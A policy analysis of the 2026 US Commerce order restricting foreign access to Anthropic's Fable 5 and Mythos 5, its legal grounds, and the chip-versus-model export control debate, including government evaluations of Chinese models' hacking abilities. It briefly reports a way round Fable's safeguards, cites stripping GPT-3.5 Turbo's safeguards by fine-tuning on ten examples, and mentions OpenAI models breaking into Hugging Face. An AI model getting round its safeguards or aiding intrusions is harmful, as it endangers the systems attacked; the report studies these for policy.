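Some observers suspected a political motive. The government was already trying to blacklist Anthropic as a supply-chain risk because the company would not let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein adds that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. But two weeks later the administration asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, to limit the release of its newest models, which makes a political motive less likely.

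Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the decision before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He would neither confirm nor deny the report about Jassy, and said risk assessment was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic said CAISI researchers who tested Fable's original and revised safeguards agreed they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if officials thought even very strong safeguards left too much risk in a model this good at hacking.

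Kessler also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, had not formally reviewed the letter. BIS does not need their approval to issue an is-informed letter.

### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick wrote that their work had "yielded significant progress", according to Fortune (2026). The letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, Mondaq reports. The partners were US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure.

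The second letter left Fable restricted, so for four days the government allowed some use of Mythos while still restricting Fable, which had more safeguards. Anthropic knew who every Mythos customer was, while anyone could sign up for Fable, which makes the difference in treatment less odd.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide again the next day. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

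Anthropic's own list of commitments is more specific:

- Government testers will get expanded early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards.
- Anthropic will quickly tell officials about significant ways around its safeguards, and let them test its fixes.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will help to develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

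Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report over 99% of the time but flags more harmless coding requests than before.

The government had restricted foreign users, but it settled for these terms on safeguards and testing, which affect Americans as much as foreigners. Export law gave it a quick way to pressure a developer over a safety problem that was not specific to exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggests that, without broader safety rules for AI, Commerce may have had no option other than a private, one-off order.

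### The two legal grounds

Lutnick's letter cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that they will go to military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

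The government still has to show that somebody exports something when a foreigner uses Fable. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control.

Model weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But they stay on the developer's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on weights would have affected only Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic probably needed some of those employees to fix the problem that worried the government.

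The EAR define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use another item. If a model's answer contains information that a foreigner needs to build a controlled hacking tool, sending that answer might be an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the letter named the models, not their answers, and identified no controlled item that the answers would help make.

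In practice, the letter restricted use of the model, and this restriction has the weakest legal basis. BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, treat remote use of software as outside export controls. BIS added in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as its release. Someone who asks Fable a question sees the answer but not the weights, the design or the code.

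Commerce could reply that distillation makes access a slow form of release. Harvard Law Review compares this to object code, the version of a program that a computer executes. Programmers can, with a lot of work, partly reconstruct source code from object code, yet the EAR do not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The analogy works for ordinary users, who learn almost nothing about how a model works, but is less convincing for a company that distils on Alibaba's scale. Distillation on that scale is a reason to require a licence for bulk extraction, but not for every conversation with a foreigner.

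Another difficulty is that the second provision has a list of countries, but the order applies it to every foreign person in the world. Mondaq calls this unprecedented, though it accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give BIS some basis for seeing a military-intelligence risk. There is a practical case for the wider scope, because Chinese developers had been reaching Claude through resellers and false accounts, and a letter that covered only the listed countries might have changed little. That would justify stricter checks on customers, but it is a much weaker reason to require a licence for a Canadian engineer at a known American company.

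Sanctions law would have been a poor alternative. The Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but the law exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

### The lawsuit by Legion LegalTech

Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Its software developers in Canada had lost access to Fable, and Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the statute and asked the court to set the order aside. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked what would stop the government from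 doing the same to OpenAI.

The court never ruled because Legion dropped its claims after Commerce lifted the order (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 2026). Anthropic chose to cooperate rather than sue (HSF Kramer, *License to Model*, 2026). Commerce can therefore use the same legal theory in its next letter. A court may again not get to test that theory if Commerce lifts the next order as quickly and the developer again prefers to negotiate.

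### How the order compares with a chip control

| | Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | All use stopped within hours | New sales can stop in a day, but chips already abroad keep working |
| Reversibility | Fable returned the day after the order ended | Sales can resume, but buyers may have found other suppliers |
| Who bears the cost | Anthropic and all users of the models, including Americans | Mainly chipmakers and foreign buyers |
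| Selective compliance | Not possible at short notice | Usually possible, because the seller has a named buyer and destination |
| Exemptions for allies | None at first, then only for approved organisations | Routine, by country and by the location of a company's headquarters |

BIS also used a letter to stop Nvidia's H20 sales to China in April 2025, so the legal tool does not explain the difference in speed. An ordinary chip control stops only future deliveries. A hosted model needs the developer's servers for every answer, so an access order can also cut off people who are already using it.

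The order was easy to reverse for the same reason. Nobody had to rebuild anything, and Anthropic restored Fable within a day. Nvidia, by contrast, could not simply resume its earlier sales when the United States allowed H20 exports again, because Beijing restricted imports. Users of a hosted model may also leave permanently if they fear another shutdown, though 18 days gave them little time to switch.

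Chip controls can be very expensive for the seller, as Nvidia found with the H20, but otherwise they mostly hurt the foreign buyers that the government means to restrict. In June, most of the people who lost access to the models were under no suspicion. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and governments in allied countries had no contractual remedy. Some of those allies had been using the models for cyber defence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

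Much of this harm arose because Anthropic could not sort its users by citizenship or nationality, whereas a chipmaker can cancel the orders from one country and fill the rest. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect this data. Anthropic may therefore be able to comply more selectively with another order. The data would make honest users easy to sort, but not distillers, who use false accounts.

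BIS could have exempted allies from the start. Its chip rules have long distinguished between countries, and the AI Diffusion Rule did the same for model weights. But Anthropic would still have needed to verify users' nationalities. The 26 June exemption avoided this problem by approving organisations along with their foreign employees. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its international partners.

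### What an access control adds to chip controls

Access controls cover one danger that chip controls miss. A hacker who gets help from Fable needs no AI chips, because the model runs on the developer's chips. Controls on weights don't prevent this either, since the hacker never has the weights. The only effective controls on this kind of misuse are the developer's safeguards and its choice of customers, and the June order involved the government in both.

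The order did much less against distillation. It kept copiers from using Fable for 18 days, but they could still use Anthropic's older models, such as Opus. Fable was available for only about 19 days (four in June and 15 in July) before Kimi K3 opened to users on 16 July. If US agencies are right that Fable data went into K3, Moonshot needed very little time to collect it, and a short shutdown is a poor defence. Permanent checks on customers would probably do more, and developers can introduce them without an export order.

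An access order also would not stop a spy from stealing the weights or a foreign company from training its own model. It is therefore a narrower complement to chip controls than the weights control that BIS deleted in November. It suits an emergency in which the danger comes from using a hosted model, particularly if the developer can tell its customers apart. It cannot be used against open models, because people run those on their own machines.

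### Voluntary review before release

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that took a much gentler approach. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* told agencies to set up a review process within 60 days:

- The NSA, the government's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests.
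- A developer can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government together select the trusted partners that get early access.

A clause in the review section also specifies that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that the June letter went against this approach. The letter probably did not violate the order, though, because the clause limits only what agencies can do under that section, and the order leaves their powers under other laws intact.

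OpenAI went through a similar process before the details were ready. On 26 June it released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It did so at the government's request but objected that such a process should not become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration approved a broad launch 12 days later. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI's consent meant little after what happened to Anthropic, and that the programme is voluntary "in name only". Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion from the other side of American politics.

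Kessler's testimony gives their argument some support. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that developers had now seen that BIS could restrict a model's spread if its maker stayed outside the executive order's process. A developer can still decline to take part, but it would risk getting a letter like the one Anthropic received.

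The main difference between this arrangement and chip controls is that outsiders can find out little about it. An exporter can look up the TPP limit for a chip and calculate whether it needs a licence. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained at the same hearing that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies. Mondaq suggests that the government could instead publish a control under 0Y521, a temporary category in the EAR for technologies that have no classification yet, so that all developers would know which abilities trigger it. Kessler told the committee to expect more rules on releasing advanced models, but he doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security".

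The administration finished its framework for voluntary review in August and presented it to industry, according to WCBI's *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the administration had not released the text. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still secret. Outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented American developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

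## Whether the controls have slowed Chinese AI

On most measures from 2026, the strongest Chinese models are four to eight months behind the strongest American ones. It is much harder to tell how much of that gap the export controls caused, because nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed if China had kept buying American chips freely.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Evaluators usually measure the gap by finding an American model that performs about as well as a new Chinese one and counting the months between their releases. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many tests. CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) in July. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.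 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

| Source | Period or date | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | From January 2026 | Best open and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
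| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Open and closed models, length of tasks | 4.4 months |

CAISI gave V4 Pro nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then used a statistical method from school testing, in which a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability:

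p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

Fitting this formula to all the results gives each model a single ability score. CAISI scales the scores so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving. V4 Pro's score matched that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

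DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were only two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference between DeepSeek's results and CAISI's. On three mathematics contests, V4 Pro finished within three percentage points of GPT-5.5, but both scored at least 96%, and tests that easy can't separate strong models. On PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, and it has never published PortBench, so developers could not have trained on it.

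GLM-5.2 had a similar reception. Axios reported in June that Silicon Valley was excited about it as a Chinese model that could match the agentic abilities of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, but it scored 42% on PortBench to Opus 4.8's 61%. Some of the smallest published gaps may also understate the difference. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the top American and Chinese models 2.7% apart in April, but that figure depends on which tests are included.

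The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI has a political agenda, and CAISI does belong to the department that runs the export controls. But Epoch AI and AISI, which are outside the US government, found gaps of a similar size.

### Is the gap narrowing?

The gap probably narrowed in the first half of 2026. AISI had estimated that open models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind in hacking. CAISI's data still pointed to a widening gap in May, but its July estimate of GLM-5.2's lag was two months shorter than its estimate for V4 Pro.

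A single release can move these figures a lot. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index when it came out in July but had dropped to ninth by mid-September (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026). A Chinese model looks closest to the leaders in the weeks before American developers release competing models. By late November, Ahmed was warning of a gap of up to nine months (*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, 2026).

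Mozilla calculates that the length of the tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, an AI executive, made a similar prediction in NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. But Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy. Its projection also assumes that Chinese developers will keep the chips and training data they had in the summer.

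Months are an imperfect measure of the lag because their significance depends on how fast the leaders are moving. At Mozilla's rate for closed models, a 4.4-month lag means the leader can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the follower can. If American progress became twice as fast, the same lag would mean tasks about three times as long.

### Kimi K3 and cyberattacks

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out four days before Moonshot published the model's weights. It reports a two-part joint test.

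In the first test, the model received 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and had to build the most powerful attack it could from each. It earned partial credit for milestones such as crashing the program or reading its memory. The last milestone was running the attacker's own code, which lets the attacker take over the target. Kimi K3 never reached it, while the best American models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

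In the second part, the model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven.

Kimi K3 still improved a good deal on GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released a month earlier. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on the network and scored 24% on the V8 flaws, where Kimi K3 scored 32%. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports a similar pattern in a separate test, in which Kimi K3 was far more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks but produced no verified solution on the hardest set of problems.

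The joint test was preliminary. Its estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability was based only on the V8 flaws, and the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The evaluators also switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers would have received less help from those models than the evaluators did.

The argument for pairing chip controls with model controls is stronger for some attacks than for others. In July 2026, an attacker who wanted to turn a browser flaw into a working takeover had a strong reason to steal an American model, because Kimi K3 could not do this. An attacker who already had a foothold in a small, badly defended network could download Kimi K3 and let it try repeatedly, so protecting American weights would do much less to stop that attacker.

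### The gap in computing power

China is much further behind in computing power than in the ability of its models. Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling imply that China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. In 2026, Nvidia will produce that much computing power for customers worldwide about every month.

Comparing the sizes of individual training runs is more direct. The estimates below are from Epoch AI, which labels all but the last speculative.

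| Model | Developer | Release | Training operations | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

Grok 4 took about 120 times as many operations to train as Kimi K2 Thinking but scored only 2.4 points higher, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5 took about 16 times as many and scored 5 points higher.

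The lag would be much longer if a model's ability depended only on the number of operations used to train it. If the operations needed to reach a given level halve every 8.4 months, as the 2024 CNAS report estimated, a developer limited to training runs the size of Kimi K2 Thinking's would match GPT-5 after about 33 months, and one limited to runs the size of Qwen3-Max's would match it after about 18 months. By CAISI's measure, DeepSeek matched GPT-5 after eight months.

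Some combination of larger training runs, better methods and the use of American models' answers as training data must explain the difference. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) favours skill as the explanation, at least for Z.ai, noting that the company has worked on its line of models for longer than almost anyone in the industry.

Chinese developers are reportedly short of chips. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times that relies on unnamed sources, says that Moonshot trains mainly on rented computing power and prefers providers abroad. Moonshot reportedly expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, and the report's source thought that capacity inside China could not make up for the loss. Kimi K4 might then arrive around the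 middle of 2027. Moonshot has also reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia and is looking for computing power in Europe.

These are forecasts, and a developer that is running late has a reason to blame US export controls. Moonshot's search for chips in Europe is better evidence, because a company with enough chips in China would have little need to look abroad.

### Why people read the same gap in opposite ways

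An export control's effect is a difference between two gaps:

effect of the controls = gap with controls − gap without controls

Evaluators can measure how far Chinese AI lags behind American AI, but not how far it would lag without the controls. If the lag is seven months and would have been seven months anyway, the controls had no effect on it. If it would have been two months, the controls gained the United States five. People estimate the lag without controls based on what they already believe about chips.

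Critics of the controls argue that denying China chips has failed, because a Chinese model ranked third in the world almost four years after the first chip rules. Supporters reply that Chinese developers, whose training runs are small, would be even closer to the lead if they could buy chips freely. They add that much of the recent catching up depended on rented American chips and on answers from American models, and that tighter rules could restrict access to both.

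The figures fit both the view that the controls have slowed Chinese AI and the view that they have failed, and people can defend either view against almost any result. Supporters can credit the controls for a wide gap between American and Chinese models and blame leaks for a narrow one. Critics can cite a narrow gap as proof of failure and dismiss a wide one as a temporary effect of the latest American release. The next measurement would test either view only if its proponents predicted the result beforehand.

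### What evidence could separate them

Epoch AI's series begins in 2023, after the first chip rules, so it can't be used to compare Chinese AI before and after the controls. Comparisons with other countries are a poor substitute, but France's example shows that access to chips is not enough to produce a leading model. French companies can buy American chips freely, yet Mistral Medium 3, a French model from May 2025, scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index, below the 139.4 scored by a model Alibaba had released a week earlier.

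A Chinese lag could also have causes other than the controls. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that DeepSeek had about one-twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025 and that Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth of American salaries. These differences are not fully independent of the controls, however. Qian adds that a shortage of computing power leaves researchers less free to try out ideas, which makes Chinese companies less attractive to work for.

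If chip rules slow Chinese AI, the gap between American and Chinese models should widen some time after each rule. The delay is hard to predict because companies stockpile chips and memory before a rule takes effect, and a model released today may reflect purchases from two years ago. The gap in hacking skills narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, while Chinese developers could still rent chips abroad and were collecting American models' answers on a large scale. This fits both the supporters' account and the simpler explanation that Chinese engineers were improving.

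The November 2026 rule on rented chips is a better test. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, that month, but the release was late. The rule can hardly have been the original cause, because it had been in force for only a week when Reuters reported the delay. One of Reuters' sources partly blamed American developers' defences against distillation, and said the new rule could push the release into 2027.

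**Dependence on American models.** *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese AI ability into a part that comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and similar routes. Nobody has measured the second part, which is roughly what perfect controls could remove. The cleanest experiment would be to train the same base model twice, once with Claude's answers and once without, but the developers that hold those answers have no reason to publish the result.

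The available evidence is testimony. Reuters' sources said that the defences had slowed both Z.ai and Moonshot, and that Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. Moonshot says Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture. The sources' account is plausible, because a developer probably wouldn't look for new models to distill if their answers were of little use. But it doesn't show how many months of development distillation saves.

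It may eventually be possible to tell the effects of the two pressures apart. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that defences against distillation mostly affect post-training, the later stage that refines a model for particular tasks, and so delay interim releases. Limits on rented chips affect pretraining, the long first stage that a new flagship needs. On that view, a disappointing successor to GLM-5.4, which Z.ai built on an existing model, would suggest that the distillation defences were the cause, while a late Kimi K4 would suggest that the chip rule was.

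The division is becoming less clear, though. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that Qian cites, estimates that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and projects that it will take 55% by late 2026. If Chinese developers make the same shift, a shortage of chips will hold back their post-training as well.

### Training the best model and serving many users

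Lennart Heim of RAND expected a country short of chips to serve fewer users. Prices show little sign of this so far. AISI calculated that a full attempt at the simulated company network cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI compared V4 Pro with a smaller and cheaper American model, GPT-5.4 mini, and found that V4 Pro ranged from 53% less expensive to 41% more expensive. A company very short of chips to serve its customers would normally charge more, but DeepSeek may be selling below cost, and its design needs less computation per answer.

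Chinese models are also popular abroad. In August 2026, seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers access models, were Chinese models with open weights. But anyone can run an open model, and American data centres may be running these on Nvidia chips, so their popularity is poor evidence that China has enough chips. Publishing weights does let a Chinese developer reach users whom it could not serve itself.

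A developer earns less from a model it releases openly. Closed models took 96% of the revenue on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Lower revenue leaves less money for the next model, and tests of current models would not show that effect.

Users who want to run an open model on their own hardware face a larger gap than the headline figures show. On Mozilla's chart, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the best open model overall, and the best one that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below.

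### No test of both controls together

BIS never enforced its control on model weights, and its order restricting access to two Anthropic models lasted 18 days. Developers take months to prepare a flagship model, so neither control could have had a measurable effect on the gap. The United States has therefore never tested chip controls and model controls together, and none of the figures above can show whether the combination works.

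The closest thing to a test of the pairing argument began on 19 November 2026, when BIS restricted chip rentals while American developers were voluntarily blocking distillation. If the argument is right, losing access to both rented chips and distillation should slow a company more than the combined effects of losing each alone. Moonshot is the obvious case to watch, because it relied on rented chips and, according to Anthropic, on Claude's answers. Z.ai and DeepSeek may lose less from the rental rule because they have been adapting to Huawei's chips.

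Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. If it can, Moonshot may recover by switching suppliers, and the gap could close again even with both restrictions in place.

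## Chips only, models only, both or neither: how analysts disagree

Analysts disagree about whether the United States should control exports of both chips and models, a combination that has not been tested. Much of their disagreement is about allies. Controls aimed at China can also make customers in Paris, Delhi or Rio de Janeiro doubt American suppliers, and critics think controlling both could drive these customers to Chinese chips and Chinese models.

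### Control both

IAPS wants the government to punish distillation as part of a "defense-in-depth strategy" that also includes chip controls. It cites an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent over $18 billion since 2024 on computing power for research and development. A company that distils their models gets some of the benefit of that spending without paying for it.

Anthropic also supports chip controls and defences against distillation, and it stands to gain from both. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, and a distilled model can offer similar abilities at a lower price. But Anthropic objected to the June order on its own models. It wants to keep out customers who copy Claude, not to need a licence for every foreigner who uses it.

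Chatham House would go further and limit how people use hosted models. It compares AI controls with those on spyware, where brokers and resellers reportedly helped the trade grow despite regional export controls. It therefore thinks layered controls work only if allied countries coordinate them, because people usually evade controls through gaps between countries' rules.

Chatham House also finds Washington's policy erratic and warns American allies against depending on it. It advises them to spread their AI infrastructure across like-minded countries. This is sensible for the allies, but it would make joint controls harder to set up, because Washington would have to persuade governments that needed its chips and models less.

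IAPS relies on penalties for copying and Chatham House relies on supervised access, but neither asks BIS to bring back its licence requirement for model weights. Neither approach would do much about open models, and Chatham House's would also put more checks on friendly customers.

### Control chips and leave models open

The best argument for controlling only hardware is practical. Governments can find chips, count them and refuse to supply them, while a model is a file that can be copied. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, adds an argument about fairness. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer AI chips. Most other countries can realistically have a model of their own only by downloading one that somebody else has trained.

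Gomes also doubts that keeping weights secret makes a model safe. In an experiment the paper cites, researchers removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, by retraining it on ten examples through OpenAI's service for less than 20 cents. But OpenAI can inspect what customers upload or close the service, which nobody can do with a model that people run on their own machines.

American chip controls mostly restrict who may buy chips. Gomes instead proposes allowing wider sales, provided that the chips contain tamper-resistant checks. New chips would keep records of large training runs. They would run the most capable models only in registered installations, so that nobody could secretly make more copies. They would also report to an oversight body at regular intervals, and lose some of their functions if they missed a report.

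Limiting models to registered installations is a control on models, even though the chip enforces it. A model limited this way is not open in the usual sense, so Gomes ends up restricting the most powerful models after all. Gomes compares the slow replacement of existing chips with the gradual phase-out of leaded petrol, but the comparison is less reassuring for a danger that can arise from just one copy of a model and a few old chips.

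Since BIS deleted its control on model weights, US policy has been close to chips-only, though the Commerce Department can still restrict a model by letter.

### Sell chips and guard the best models

The opposite policy would protect only the strongest models and let American companies sell chips freely. Foreign developers would build on American hardware and get used to its software, and their purchases would help pay for the next generation of chips. The most dangerous abilities would stay on American servers.

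It is hard to find anyone who defends controlling only models as a complete policy. The US government came closest to adopting that policy in the first half of 2026, when it opened a route for H200 sales to China in January and restricted two Anthropic models in June, but it kept its restrictions on better chips.

Nvidia, which sells chips, has opposed both kinds of control. Jensen Huang, who ran the company until November 2026, said of the limits on its sales to China that "this mistake is hard to unwind", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's China dilemma*. He didn't want to guard models either. Franco reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI* that Huang wanted American companies to be free to run Chinese models and wanted Anthropic to offer Mythos as a service. Huang also defended distillation as a form of learning, according to The Indian Express' *‘Free AI is great’*.

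Huang openly stated Nvidia's commercial interest: "Free AI should be great for chips." The company earns money whenever somebody runs a model on its hardware, whoever trained the model. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps* adds that Nvidia owns Hugging Face, the site where many people download open models.

Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang makes X debut with urgent open-source AI plea* (2026) reports that 25 companies, including Nvidia, signed the July letter against restricting open models. Several have similar interests in open models. Microsoft rents out computers that can run them, and Meta has published models of its own. OpenAI and Anthropic, which did not sign, lose customers when a free model is good enough.

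A serious weakness of controlling only models is that a rival can still buy chips and train its own. In the invented example earlier, the rival did this at a cost of 10, instead of the 16 it faced under both controls. The hope of keeping China dependent on American hardware also looks weak while Beijing is steering its companies away from the H200.

### Control neither

In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) reject export controls on both chips and models. Two critics at Washington think tanks, James Lewis of CEPA and Mark Jamison of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), have narrower objections. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026), Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University criticises only the controls on models.

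| Critic | On chips | On models |
|---|---|---|
| Graylin and Rosenwasser | The controls failed and may have sped up China's progress | Keep American models open to the world and regulate them at home |
| Lewis (CEPA) | Almost nothing, except that China sells low-cost ones | The June order was irrelevant to the danger and sent customers to China |
| Jamison | Doubts that controls on American chips can solve the problem | Deny them to rivals, restrict clear military uses and sell to everyone else |
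| MacCarthy | Nothing | Replace export controls with shared safety tests for American and Chinese models |

Of these critics, only Graylin and Rosenwasser clearly hold the "neither" position. They point out that the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of chip controls, though nobody knows how much narrower it would have been without them. They also argue that China cannot be putting the race for the best AI above everything else, because Beijing discouraged Chinese developers from buying the H200 even though it was better than Chinese chips. This evidence weakens another of their claims, that American denial forced China to build its own chip supply. If Beijing turns down American chips when they are available, it would probably have supported Huawei even without the controls.

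Their argument about staff is stronger. Up to 70% of the technical staff at leading American AI companies were born abroad, so a rule that bars foreigners from a model can lock out many of the people who built it. The government can fix this by exempting employees, as it did for Anthropic two weeks after the order.

Lewis thinks the government misjudged the risk. Lewis argues that hackers already had automated tools for finding software flaws, that several other countries are nearly as good at hacking as the United States, and that the real problem is how much commercial software is insecure. Lewis would have the government require companies to use AI to find and fix those flaws, which would help with or without export controls. But Lewis also wrote that AI had produced no real-world example of the danger, and that claim looks weaker now that OpenAI models have broken into Hugging Face.

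Jamison doubts chip controls because of reports that a Chinese model released in June might match Mythos at hacking and was trained on Chinese chips. Jamison seems to mean GLM-5.2, which British and American government testers later judged to be at least four months behind the best closed models at hacking.

Graylin and Rosenwasser want models to undergo safety tests before release, as does MacCarthy. MacCarthy would have independent auditors test every model for risks in hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. Cloud companies and download sites could host a foreign open model only if it had passed. Because such tests would apply to foreigners and Americans alike, they suit a problem like the one with Fable's safeguards better than an export order does. They would not stop anyone from stealing weights or distilling a model that had passed.

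### What allies fear

The June order took effect three days before the G7 summit began in France. President Emmanuel Macron said it was good that American officials recognised how dangerous advanced models could be, but called their response "strictly nationalist", according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). He warned that American AI companies could lose value if Washington switched off access. He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down.

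India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, argued that democracies need free access to advanced AI to protect their critical infrastructure, according to the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua, which draws on TechCrunch and the Financial Times. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, writes in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that Washington faces a trade-off because it has tried to get allies to build on American technology, which means sharing powerful models it would also like to guard. Foreign buyers have to choose between American models they could lose at any time and weaker ones, many of them Chinese, that they can keep.

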